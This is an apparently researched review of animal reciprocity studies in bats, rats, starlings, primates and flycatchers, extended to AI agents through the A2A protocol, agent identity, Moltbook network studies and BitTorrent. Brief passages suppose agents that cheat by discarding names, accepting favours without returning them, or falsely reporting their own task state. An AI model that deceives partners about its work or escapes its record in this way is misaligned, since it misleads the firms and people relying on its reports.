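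Biologists have long suspected that low-ranking female monkeys groom high-ranking ones in return for help in fights. *No evidence that grooming is exchanged for coalitionary support* (O'Hearn, Ruiz-Lambides and colleagues, 2022) tested this with rhesus macaques on an island off Puerto Rico. The researchers hid a loudspeaker near a female, played the scream of a lower-ranking female who was not a close relative, and measured how soon and for how long the listener looked towards the loudspeaker. If females give support in return for grooming, a listener should pay more attention to a caller who has groomed her. The team ran 64 trials with 39 listeners.

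| Before the listener heard the scream | Trials |
|---|---|
| The caller had groomed her within the past hour | 15 |
| A different female had groomed her within the past hour | 15 |
| The caller had groomed her often over two years, but nobody had in the past 90 minutes | 11 |
| The caller had submitted to her within the past hour | 13 |
| She had interacted with nobody for 90 minutes, and the caller was not a grooming partner | 10 |

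Females who had been groomed were no more attentive than those in the last two groups, the controls. Listeners were slower to look, and looked for less time, when the caller had recently groomed them than when the caller was another female. Frequent grooming over two years made no difference.

This conflicts with a 1984 study of vervet monkeys by Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, in which listeners looked 4.4 seconds longer on average after grooming. The macaque experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 3 to 4 seconds, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in vervets but could easily have missed a smaller one. Kinship may explain part of the conflict. Field studies seldom have full records of paternity, so some pairs that earlier researchers treated as unrelated may have shared a father. O'Hearn and colleagues could check both parents in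 a genetic pedigree going back to 1985.

Looking is also only a step towards helping, and no listener in this experiment approached the loudspeaker. The team had kept the screams short so that the monkeys would not go looking for it. Of 125 real bouts of screaming that the researchers recorded, only 13 brought help, and the help came from an unrelated female in only three of these. An exchange in which one side helps so rarely would be hard to detect by any method.

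#### Delayed grooming among chimpanzees

*Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay* addresses the narrower question of whether chimpanzees repay grooming with the same amount of grooming. The researchers observed 26 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo for 44 hours and found 832 cases in which one chimpanzee groomed another and was groomed in return. In 555 of these the two periods of grooming overlapped, and in 277 the second began after the first had ended.

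When two chimpanzees' grooming periods overlapped, each extra minute of grooming by one was associated with about 40 extra seconds by the other. When there was a break between the periods, it was associated with only about 3 extra seconds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship. Some of the match during overlapping grooming may come from the two animals starting and stopping together.

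Cristina Gomes and colleagues had found more support for reciprocity among wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire. They added up how much each chimpanzee in 91 pairs groomed the other over periods of up to 22 months, and found that the two totals became more equal as the period grew longer. The Chester researchers reply that this could happen by chance. If two chimpanzees groom each other equally often but for random lengths of time, their totals will tend to even out, just as the share of heads tends to approach half over many coin tosses. When the researchers replaced the real lengths with random ones for comparison, the delayed grooming looked no more balanced than expected by chance.

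Their data cover delays of less than four and a half hours, and the chimpanzees did groom each other back after a break. The result is therefore stronger evidence against exact repayment than against reciprocity, because a chimpanzee could favour those that groom it without keeping track of the minutes of grooming. Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) report much evidence that great apes return grooming and support in fights, though they rarely exchange food for food.

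### The comparison with humans

Any explanation of why reciprocity is rare in animals also has to fit the fact that it is common among people. Mathew (2024) discusses this contrast in *Why reciprocity is common in humans but rare in other animals*, a commentary on a model that *Nature* published the same day.

The model in *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) lets players decide how much to give instead of only whether to help. Each gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver, and the recipient then decides how much to give back. This allows a strategy that Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, which earlier models usually left out. A player who follows it returns more than they received if the gift was small, and less if it was large. For example, they might answer a gift of 0 with 0.3 and a gift of 1 with 0.7.

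In the simulations, generous players who answer small gifts with larger ones often take over at first. Once everyone is giving nearly the maximum, it hardly matters how strongly a player would respond to a small gift, so this trait drifts at random. A little drift lets ambiguous players invade. Players who always return less than they receive then replace them, and cooperation collapses, much as it does when tit-for-tat players lose the ability to retaliate. The collapse happened in games of 100 rounds, and extending them to 1,000 made little difference.

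Cooperation often survived when the players' groups also competed with one another, because this favoured groups whose members cooperated. The strategies that evolved were generous towards members of the same group and much less so towards outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people from two groups in Papua New Guinea played a single round of the game.

The model by Efferson and colleagues shows that repeated meetings may be a weaker basis for cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests. They take the rarity of reciprocity in animals from earlier literature, and their model adds no new evidence about animals. Competition between groups does not clearly set humans apart, because neighbouring groups of chimpanzees also fight.

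Another explanation, which Arizona State University's *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* attributes to Mathew and Robert Boyd, is that third parties help people resolve disputes. This could prevent the feuds that mistakes cause between tit-for-tat players. If Ann thinks Ben let her plants die and Ben blames the heatwave, a neighbour who saw him watering them can settle the matter before Ann retaliates.

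Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven combined data from existing studies and found that reciprocity was similar in monkeys, apes and humans, even after they allowed for other influences on helping, according to UC Santa Barbara. This seriously challenges the claim that animals rarely return favours, at least among primates. It is weaker evidence about why they do so, because an animal that gives most to those who give it most may be repaying them or may just spend more time with them.

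## The evidence that direct reciprocity is common but hard to detect

Biologists need either an experiment or a very long record of who helped whom to tell whether animals are repaying favours or just helping their usual companions. They have one or the other for vampire bats, Norway rats and superb starlings, and much of the evidence that reciprocity is common but easily missed comes from these species.

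### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats drink only blood and die if they go without it for two or three days. When a bat fails to feed one night, a roost-mate may regurgitate part of its meal to feed it. *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1984) made this a textbook example of reciprocity. Wilkinson found that sharing among wild bats in Costa Rica depended equally and independently on how closely two bats were related and on how much opportunity they had to return the favour.

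Most of the food sharing Wilkinson saw among vampire bats was within families. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reports that 70% of the 110 feedings were by mothers to their own pups. For 21 of the others, Wilkinson knew how closely the two bats were related and how often they roosted together. In all 21, the bats shared a roost more than 60% of the time. Sixteen of these feedings were between close relatives and only one was between non-relatives.

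The evidence for exchange between non-relatives came from captive bats. Wilkinson kept nine bats from two populations, and only two of the nine were related to each other. Each night he withheld food from one bat, returned it to its fed companions and watched for two hours. Of 13 donations, 12 came from the hungry bat's own population. On six occasions a hungry bat could have received food from unrelated bats it had fed earlier. It did so on four of them, more often than chance would predict.

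These donations are few, and they have another possible explanation. If bats feed their usual companions, food will pass in both directions even if neither bat keeps track of it. Hammerstein also objected that Wilkinson had not tested what happens to a bat that refuses to share.

In *Food sharing in vampire bats*, also from 2013, Carter and Wilkinson tested three other explanations: that bats mistake non-relatives for relatives, share with anyone in the group, or give in to harassment. Over two years they withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, and recorded 204 donations. All the bats had lived in the same cage for years.

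The best predictor of how much food one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat. Once Carter and Wilkinson allowed for this, relatedness had no detectable effect of its own, which counts against the idea that bats fed others they mistook for kin. Indiscriminate sharing would not produce this match between giving and receiving. Donors also often approached the hungry bat themselves, which they would have little reason to do if they were only giving in to harassment.

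But the timing did not fit tit-for-tat. A bat's generosity over the whole study was a better predictor of what it received than its recent generosity was. The correlation between a donation and the most recent one in the other direction was only 0.28, so the earlier donation explained about 8% of the variation in the later one.

Carter (2015) then attempted the missing test in *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*. For a time, he prevented sharing within seven pairs of females that had shared food before, so that a hungry bat could get food only from others. When he let the pairs share again, their bonds appeared unaffected. In an interview, *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015), Carter said that some donors had given much more and others less, and that he wanted to repeat the experiment for longer and with more bats. Seven pairs are too few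 to reveal a modest change, and four of the pairs were mothers and adult daughters, which have reason to feed each other anyway.

Bats may gain from helping non-relatives even without strict repayment, because helping gives them more potential donors. *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates to ensure others will feed them later* (2015) reports that bats who had fed more non-relatives received more food from outside the family when they needed it.

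Such relationships take time to form. Carter and Wilkinson housed together five females caught at sites 20 to 90 kilometres apart. The bats groomed each other more as the weeks passed, and by the third week hungry ones were begging, but none had shared food by the last trials on day 36. In a later experiment, strangers did begin sharing food. Scientific American describes the result as the first empirical support for the idea that animals "raise the stakes", starting with small favours such as grooming before they risk larger ones. This resembles the cautious opening rounds in Graser and colleagues' model. *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (2024), which examined the first six hours after 35 pairs of strangers met, suggests that first impressions matter little.

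### Norway rats

Most of the rat experiments use the same apparatus. A wire mesh separates two rats, and one can pull a stick that slides a tray towards the other. The other rat gets an oat flake and the puller gets nothing.

Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky used this task in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*. For five days, each of 19 female rats received food from unfamiliar partners that pulled for it. For another five days, it met unfamiliar partners that did not pull, and the experimenters gave it the same amount of food afterwards so that hunger would not explain any difference. After each series, the rat had seven minutes in which it could pull for a stranger. It typically pulled about six times if it had received help and five times if it had not. Rats alone in the cage pulled about twice.

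This is generalised reciprocity, and it makes direct reciprocity harder to detect, because a rat that feeds its benefactor may be willing to feed any rat. In a follow-up experiment, however, Rutte and Taborsky found that rats were about 51% more likely to help a partner that had helped them than to help a stranger after receiving help from others.

Nina Kettler and colleagues set a harder test in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*. Each of 24 rats met four partners on four consecutive days. In one version, the first three partners gave it food and the fourth did not. In the other, only the fourth did. On the fifth day, the rat met one of the four again and could pull to give that partner food. For 18 of the rats, this partner had behaved in the opposite way to the most recent one, so a rat that acted on its latest experience would have favoured the wrong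 partner.

Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more food to the partner that had helped them. They typically began pulling after 7 seconds for a helper and after 107 seconds for a non-helper. Whether they had met that partner one day or four days earlier made no difference. A rat that returns a four-day-old favour must remember it but need not weigh future rewards, so impatience for food need not prevent this kind of reciprocity.

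The main objection is that the task is artificial and the rats need long training. Before the 2007 experiment, each rat spent 35 sessions giving food to a littermate and 35 receiving it, so Rutte and Taborsky had taught their rats to take turns before testing whether receiving help made them more helpful. Training may explain why rats pull for others at all, but it explains less well why they favour helpers, because each rat trained with only one partner and could not have learned to treat partners differently.

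Kettler and colleagues used the rats that had pulled most in training as helpers and those that had pulled least as non-helpers, and they also blocked the non-helpers' tray. This is a further weakness in the design, because the two kinds of partner may have differed in more than how much they helped, in ways the tested rats could notice.

Grooming avoids the training problem because rats groom each other without being taught. Schweinfurth, Stieger and Taborsky (2017), in *Experimental evidence for reciprocity in allogrooming among wild-type Norway rats*, varied a partner's need for grooming and its behaviour, and found that females groomed reciprocally. Rats also respond to how much effort helping takes. When Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor and benefit to recipient*, made the tray harder to pull, their 14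 rats reduced their help more towards partners that had not helped them.

Schweinfurth and Call describe another control, in which rats received food in a partner's presence but not from that partner. These rats did not repay the partner, so a pleasant experience in a partner's company is not enough to prompt repayment. Enghelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2023), in *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats*, call the food-giving task well replicated. Many of the replications come from Taborsky's group in Bern, though Schweinfurth and Call also cite results from other laboratories.

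We know much less about how often wild rats do anything similar. Their colonies can exceed 150 animals, and much of their social life happens underground. Schweinfurth (2020), in *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, notes that nobody knows how stable the subgroups within a colony are or how often their members meet. Captive females do not seem to form lasting bonds with particular companions.

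### Superb starlings

Superb starlings live in groups of 7 to 60 birds, many of them unrelated. Several pairs in a group may breed in the same season, and other members help them feed their chicks and guard the nest. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) found that the birds often switch between breeding and helping. Of 329 birds with complete life histories, 73% changed roles more than once. A bird that switches could repay help it received earlier. Biologists usually assume that such help cannot be repaid, because in most species with helpers a bird helps when young and breeds when older.

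The researchers followed nine groups in Kenya through 40 breeding seasons over 20 years and analysed more than 12,000 visits to 410 nests. In 528 pairs, they saw one bird help the other and, in a different season, breed while the other was present and not breeding, so help could have gone both ways. They saw it do so in 142 pairs, on average 272 days apart. After they allowed for kinship, the rate of helping was 169% higher in these pairs than in the rest. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true figure, is 68% to 335%.

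Several simpler explanations do not fit the birds' behaviour. About half of the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex, so birds were not helping only to win a mate. Help received from a particular partner predicted help given to that partner much better than total help received did, so birds were not just returning favours to the group in general. Birds also gain from living in a larger group, which gives them a reason to help any breeder, but this does not explain why they concentrated their help on specific non-relatives much more than random choice would produce.

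Birds that had moved in from other groups drove the pattern. Females that stayed in their birth group never bred there, so nobody could return their help at a nest. Among males that stayed, Earl and colleagues could not separate reciprocity from kinship. Immigrants have fewer relatives in the group, so one would expect reciprocity to show among them if it matters.

The analysis has a large gap because it cannot show that receiving help caused a bird to give more, or that refusing to help would have left it worse off. Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocating if help went both ways at any time in the study, regardless of which bird helped first. Help that a bird gave in its third year could count as reciprocated because its partner helped in the ninth. This method can identify pairs that help each other a great deal, but each bird may help because it benefits from keeping a familiar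 neighbour alive, which would be pseudo-reciprocity.

Some of the other 386 pairs may also have reciprocated. The researchers saw a typical breeder and helper together on only one day, so they probably missed many returned favours. When they repeated the analysis with fewer seasons of data, three seasons were enough to detect favouritism towards relatives, but detecting reciprocity took at least 27. If they had stopped after ten years, they would have concluded that starlings favour relatives and found no sign of reciprocity.

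### Why the same data support opposite conclusions

Schweinfurth and Call observe that researchers who think reciprocity is mentally demanding conclude that it is virtually absent in animals, while those who allow for simpler forms conclude that it is widespread. They list Michael Taborsky, Joachim Frommen and Christina Riehl, who reviewed the subject in 2016, in the second group.

A strict definition of reciprocity requires an animal to give up the immediate reward of defecting for a later one, keep track of what it is owed, and retaliate when a partner does not return its help. Under a broader definition, an animal reciprocates if the help it gives depends on the help it receives. Schweinfurth and Call use the broader definition and distinguish four mechanisms that could produce reciprocity.

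| Mechanism | What the animal must keep in mind | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-wired** | Nothing, because the return follows at once | Plants and the fungi on their roots |
| **Attitudinal** | Whether its last encounter with a partner was good | Norway rats, capuchin monkeys |
| **Emotion-based** | How attached it is to a partner after many encounters | Vampire bats, capuchin monkeys |
| **Calculated** | Who gave what, how much and when | Adult humans |

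Only calculated reciprocity meets the strict definition, and Carter points out that people don't use it much with their friends. If Ann waters Ben's plants and he immediately pays her for an hour's gardening, she may be offended, because prompt repayment suggests he doesn't expect to deal with her again. Friends tolerate short-term imbalances that strangers would not, although they still notice who contributes. A biologist who spent a week looking for tit-for-tat between two friends might wrongly conclude that people don't reciprocate.

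Carter also objects to some critics' demand for proof that helping reduces the helper's reproductive success at the time. If reciprocity works, helping increases reproductive success over a lifetime, and it is unclear how anyone could measure a temporary loss within that gain. Carter and Wilkinson know of no proposed case of animal cooperation that has passed this test.

Carter is right that these requirements exclude too much. But relaxing the definition settles less of the dispute than he suggests, because even the broad version requires a causal link between help given and help received. The starling data and most of the bat data show only that help tends to go in both directions. Reciprocity in these species is therefore unproven even by Carter's definition, as he and Wilkinson said of the bats in 2013.

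Under the broad definition, Carter and Wilkinson also count an animal as reciprocating when it leaves a poor partner for a better one, although others would call this partner choice rather than partner control.

### The experiment that would decide a case

The most direct test is to stop one partner from helping and see whether it then receives less help than a partner that continued. Krams and colleagues did this with flycatchers by keeping one pair captive so that it could not help its neighbours. The birds later helped neighbours that had helped them, but not the pair that had been captive.

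Carter describes several follow-ups that make this one of the best-tested cases in wild animals. One checked whether something was wrong with the captive pair. When the researchers put an owl near that pair's nest, the third pair, which had never needed the captive pair's help, joined them in eight of nine trials. The birds that the captive pair had failed to help stayed away.

Another experiment varied why a pair failed to help. In some trials the researchers removed a pair but played its alarm calls, so it seemed to be home but unwilling to come. Its neighbours later helped it in only 2 of 20 cases. In other trials the pair was missing and the researchers played no calls, and the neighbours later helped it in 20 of 21. These birds seem to have told a partner that would not help from one that could not, which Hammerstein doubted animals could do.

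Whether flycatchers reciprocated also depended on the distance between nests. When nests were only 20 to 24 metres apart, the birds helped their neighbours regardless of whether those neighbours had helped them. At that distance, an owl near one nest also threatens the other, so attacking it is mutualism. When nests were 69 to 84 metres apart, the birds helped only neighbours that had helped them before.

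*Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, still suggests considering other explanations for these joint attacks, which biologists call mobbing. Birds that join an attack run less risk than those that start it, and they often belong to other species, which are unlikely to keep track of favours. This may explain why birds join mobs in general, but it does not explain why the same birds would help a neighbour that had been absent and not one that had seemed to refuse.

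The difference between absence and refusal also matters in Carter's work on bats. He kept the usual donors away from a hungry bat, which may have had no reason to think that they had refused to share. A better test would keep a donor in view that was well fed but seemed unwilling to share. It would have to record both grooming and food sharing, because a bat that could not share blood might make up for it by grooming more.

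Such a test would have to run for a long time. Suppose Ann helps Ben in proportion to his record of returning her favours. If he has returned a favour each summer for two summers and then fails once, his record falls from 100% to 67%, and she will noticeably cut back. After twenty summers, the same failure lowers it only to 95%. She follows the same rule in both cases, but a biologist would need many observations to see any response in the long relationship. This may be why Carter found no change after his bats missed a few meals from each other.

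Experiments with capuchin monkeys support the idea that older bonds can hide short-term responses. In tests with two monkeys, how much food one let the other take predicted how much it got back. When a third monkey was present and they could choose between partners, this link was weaker, and relationship quality was the best predictor. Carter and Wilkinson propose testing bats with and without other partners available, which would show whether a bat punishes a partner that stops sharing or replaces it.

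Earl and colleagues suggest using recorded calls to simulate starlings that are present but not helping. Researchers have used a similar method with dwarf mongooses, small African carnivores that take turns watching for predators. They played recordings that made a particular mongoose seem to be on guard more often, and its companions groomed it more later that day. This shows that wild animals can make one service contingent on a different one, but over hours rather than the months or years that matter for starlings.

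### How common it is

Direct reciprocity exists in animals. In the flycatcher and rat experiments, changing what one animal did changed how others treated it. Their behaviour can be explained without assuming that they keep a tally of favours or plan ahead, which weakens the argument that reciprocity must be rare because animals cannot count well or wait for rewards.

Outside the laboratory, the most likely cases of direct reciprocity are mostly between animals in lasting relationships. Vampire bats may keep the same companions for more than ten years, and starlings return favours across seasons. Flycatchers return favours sooner, but even their neighbours cannot easily leave while they have a nest. Rats are an exception, since they reciprocate with animals they have met only once, but nobody has shown that they do this in the wild.

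Biologists don't know how common reciprocity is among animals. They have not tested a representative sample of species, and have concentrated on those where they already suspected it. Failures to find reciprocity are also hard to interpret. The starlings would have counted as a negative result for the first ten years, and even after twenty, nobody has done the experiment that would confirm that they reciprocate.

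## Whether deployed AI agents meet the conditions for reciprocity

The proposed reasons why reciprocity is rare in animals lead to opposite predictions about AI agents. If animals seldom reciprocate because they forget favours and cannot wait for repayment, software can avoid both problems, since a program can store every dealing and doesn't get hungry while it waits. If they seldom reciprocate because partners can leave, AI agents have the same problem, but worse. A hamlet fish can only leave for other fish on its reef, while a purchasing agent may be able to contact thousands of sellers in an afternoon.

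The animal evidence suggests, though not decisively, that partners leaving is a bigger obstacle to reciprocity than poor memory. Rats reciprocate but show no sign of tracking how much each partner has given and received, and most of the likely cases of reciprocity outside the laboratory involve partners that stay together. If this pattern is general, giving AI agents a good memory will not be enough to sustain reciprocity.

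### Trained, not evolved

Agents also differ from animals in where their dispositions come from. A tendency to return favours spreads among animals only if those that have it leave more offspring. An agent gets its tendencies from the developer that trains the model and the firm that writes its instructions.

Developers can avoid some of the difficulties that arise when reciprocity has to evolve. They can build agents that cooperate first and check that these agents still retaliate when a partner defects, an ability that evolving players may lose by chance.

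Because AI agents are designed, their behavior can also change suddenly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. An update to one family could make a large share of agents more forgiving or greedier within days.

The rarity of reciprocity in animals is therefore weak evidence that it will be rare among agents. The theory of repeated games applies to agents better than the animal evidence does, because it depends on payoffs rather than ancestry. If a firm earns more when its agent accepts a favour and doesn't return it, the firm has a reason to instruct the agent to do that, however cooperative the model was trained to be.

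### Memory and patience

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. For an agent to remember a partner, its developer must save a record outside the model and put the relevant part back into the text that the model reads. This is not hard, so whether an agent remembers its partners depends mostly on whether somebody decides that it should.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a shared standard that lets agents built by different companies give each other work, provides some of the means for reciprocity. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees A2A, describes the protocol's unit of work as a "task" with an ID, a state and a history. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, a task can also carry an optional second ID that links it to related work.

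Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains that the current version of A2A lets an agent list its earlier tasks, so a client can find those tasks even if it has lost their IDs. But the standard software keeps tasks in temporary memory by default. Unless the developer connects a database, the agent loses them all when the program restarts.

Even a complete list of tasks is not quite a record of favours, because it shows how often a partner finished what it took on but not whether the work was good or whether the partner gave up anything to do it. A2A has a separate state for tasks that an agent has rejected, which could help a firm distinguish a partner that was unwilling to help from one that was unable to. Flycatchers had to work this out from alarm calls. But the agent reports its own state, so a cheat can report a false one.

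Impatience is easier to remove, since a developer can build an agent that values a later reward as highly as an immediate one. But the way an agent is trained or judged can make it impatient again. A developer that trains an agent only on its success in single tasks gives it no incentive to consider what a partner does after the task ends, and a principal that judges its agent on this month's savings has a similar effect.

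### Names that cost nothing

Remembering a partner's past behaviour helps an agent only if it can recognise that partner. Under A2A, an agent introduces itself with an "agent card", which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as a "self-describing manifest" of the agent's identity and abilities. An agent can sign its card cryptographically so that others can detect tampering. Ghumare stresses that the signature protects the card but does not establish who is behind it. An agent that verifies the signature must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key.

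Many agents provide less identification than a signed card. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, only six supported A2A, all of them on platforms for businesses. Seven published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests to websites. The survey predates version 1.0 of A2A, so adoption of these measures has probably risen.

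Public standards are at an early stage too. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. They propose to start with agents inside a company and leave outside agents from untrusted sources until later, although reciprocity would matter most with those outside agents. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice of a talk on NIST's next steps.

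An agent that can freely change its name can escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models this problem with many players who meet random partners. Players can see the history attached to a partner's name, but anyone can start again under a new name. A new name might therefore belong to an honest newcomer or to a cheat who has discarded an old one.

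Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment from established players until they have a good record. A cheat who changes names must then start over. This works for the same reason that the cautious opening rounds discourage players from leaving a partner. Friedman and Resnick proved that, if players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. As long as players can change names freely, honest newcomers must also put up with the poor treatment, though only cheats deserve it.

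The alternative is to make names expensive or impossible to replace. Suppose that agents play for Ann and Ben's payoffs and treat strangers well. A cheat that takes a new name for every deal gets 3 each time, while an honest agent gets 2, so any fee above 1 per name removes the gain from cheating. The honest agent pays the fee only once. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 more per deal than mutual defection, so a fee of 1 takes 1% of that gain from an agent that makes a hundred deals under its name, but all of it from an agent that makes only one.

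A name is worth paying for only if it outlasts the agent that first uses it. This is awkward for software agents, whose tasks AGNTCY describes as "bounded, short-lived, different every time".

### Who the partner is

If Ben lets Ann's plants die and she then withholds help from him, the person responsible loses out. With AI agents, the partner could be the running program, the model behind it or the principal it acts for, and retaliation affects each differently.

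When an AI agent refuses to help another agent, the party that refused is the running program, or instance. That instance may stop for good when its task ends, and the next one the same firm starts may have no record of the refusal. Once the instance has stopped, the other agent can no longer retaliate against it.

The model lasts longer, but thousands of unrelated firms may use it. If an agent was cheated by one Claude-based agent and then refused to deal with any of them, it would also punish firms that had no part in the cheating. The model can also change while the partner stays the same, since nine of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey let customers choose among models from different providers.

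It makes most sense to treat the principal as the partner in reciprocity, because it owns the money, suffers when others stop helping, and will still be there next year. For example, two haulage firms might use agents to offer each other spare space on their lorries. One firm's agent arranges to carry a pallet for the other firm at short notice. By the time the second firm has space to offer in return, both firms may have started new agent sessions or changed models. If the firms record favours in their own databases, the new agents can carry on where the old ones stopped. This would be direct reciprocity between the two firms, with their agents handling the administration.

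Proposals for agent identity tend to tie an agent to the person or organisation it acts for. AGNTCY holds that an agent should be able to prove which organisation it represents and what that organisation has authorised it to do. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human one. But a principal can also escape its record, for example by setting up a new company, and a private person may not want every seller's agent to know who they are. Friedman and Resnick suggested a compromise for people online, in which each person gets a single free pseudonym that cannot be replaced, though someone must check that nobody gets a second one.

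### Meeting again and moving on

The chance of another meeting also depends on whether the partners are instances or firms. Two instances that meet over one task have almost no chance of meeting again. They may also know which exchange is their last, in which case reciprocity gives them no reason to cooperate. Two firms that trade every week may have a continuation probability close to 1, and neither knows when the relationship will end.

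For firms, then, the more serious question is how easily a partner can leave, because the prospect of meeting again does not deter a partner from cheating if it can easily find someone else to work with. Standards like A2A exist partly to make switching easy. An agent's A2A card shows complete strangers what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.

Changing partners still takes some effort. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents, so each developer must find or build a directory. The protocol describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so matching an agent to a job takes some judgement. Two firms may also have to sign contracts before their agents can deal with each other. These obstacles give an agent that might cheat a reason to stay with its current partner and cooperate. Better directories would make agents more useful but also make reciprocity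 between them harder to sustain.

Speed partly makes up for this, because fast agents lose less by starting cautiously. With T cautious rounds at the start of each partnership, an honest player averages 1 + δ^T per round, which gave Ann and Ben 1.64 for two rounds at δ = 0.8. Software agents could divide their business into a hundred tiny exchanges, which people would find tedious, and so reach a continuation probability of 0.99, raising the average to 1.98. At that probability, someone who waits through the two cautious rounds, cheats once and leaves would average 1.66.

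### Moltbook

The largest public record of AI agents interacting comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026 and now belongs to Meta. It works like Reddit, with agents posting in themed communities and commenting on one another's posts. People are only supposed to watch.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 115,031 comments. It counts a link from one agent to another if the first ever replied to the second. About 20% of these links ran both ways, compared with 30 to 70% in some human networks, and 93.5% of comments got no reply. Half the comments were written on a single day near the end of the period, which left little time for replies, but agents could respond quickly. The first comment on a post typically came within 24 seconds.

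Studies over longer periods found even less. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered the first month, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered the first 40 days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reported the lowest figure, but its data collection was limited to comments made directly on posts. It would have missed post authors' replies to those comments, so its figure is not comparable with the others.

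| | Period in 2026 | Active agents | Links returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holtz** | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 19.7% |
| **Price and colleagues** | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | About 1% |
| **Feng and colleagues** | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | 2.9% |
| **Zerhoudi and colleagues** | 27 January–9 March | 120,852 | 3.3% |

The fall from 20% to about 3% may partly reflect missing data, because Zerhoudi and colleagues could retrieve only some of the replies deep inside discussions. Growth in the number of agents is another likely cause, since two agents are less likely to meet again among 120,000 than among 6,000.

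Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, asked whether mutual ties were rarer than chance would produce. They compared the network with random versions in which each agent had the same number of incoming and outgoing links but different partners. Groups of three agents that included a mutual tie were rarer on Moltbook than in the random versions, but so were nearly all other connected groups of three, including those with only one-way links. This is evidence that agents' contacts were thin in general, and weaker evidence about mutual ties in particular.

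The longest study, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), runs to the end of July. It compares 17.7 million Moltbook comments with Reddit comments from six months of 2008, soon after Reddit let users create their own communities. Reciprocal patterns were still rarer on Moltbook, where one pattern stood out: an agent commented on two others and neither replied. Tens of thousands of accounts lasted less than two weeks, and only hundreds lasted three months or more.

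None of this measures reciprocity in the biologists' sense. A reply takes an agent almost no effort and does little for whoever receives it, so an agent that doesn't answer isn't failing to return a favour. The comparison with people is also open to doubt. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, consider human networks a poor standard of comparison because agents have different motives and ways of communicating. Price and colleagues also report that the site had weak or no checks on who was running an account, so some of the "agents" may have been people.

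Moltbook is better evidence about whether agents on an open platform meet the conditions for reciprocity. Most of its agents did not stay long enough to meet them. By the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, 93% of the agents that had acted at least five times had gone silent. Zerhoudi and colleagues also say the agents had no persistent memory between sessions, although Di Ciocco and colleagues point out that outsiders generally cannot see what memory an owner has given an agent.

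People had also configured these agents, and the instructions explain much of what the agents did. A typical agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to trace six changes to the site's instruction files. New limits on posting took effect at once, but agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. An agent that never replies to those who reply to it may therefore just lack a checklist step for replying. This makes Moltbook poor evidence about what agents would do if their principals stood to gain from lasting partners.

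### BitTorrent

Programs acting for strangers have exchanged favours on a huge scale since the early 2000s. In BitTorrent, a system for downloading large files, everyone who downloads a file also passes parts of it on to others. This is a social dilemma, because uploading takes up part of a person's internet connection and each downloader would do best to receive without sending.

BitTorrent's inventor, Bram Cohen, described the solution in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003) and called it tit-for-tat. By default, each program uploads to four others at a time. Every ten seconds it chooses again, favouring those that have recently sent it data fastest. It also gives one other program a trial regardless of its record, and picks a new one to try every 30 seconds. Cohen compared this trial to cooperating on the first move of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The rule is also partly a form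 of partner choice, because whether a program gets anything depends on how much its rivals are sending.

Splitting a file into small pieces lets file-sharing programs reciprocate. A one-gigabyte file, for example, can be split into 4,096 pieces of 256 kilobytes each. A newcomer can trade as soon as it has received one piece, and two programs that hold different pieces can supply each other at the same time. Neither side is ever far ahead, so a partner that stops sending gains very little. Each program considers only what the other has sent in the last few seconds, so neither needs a long memory or a permanent name.

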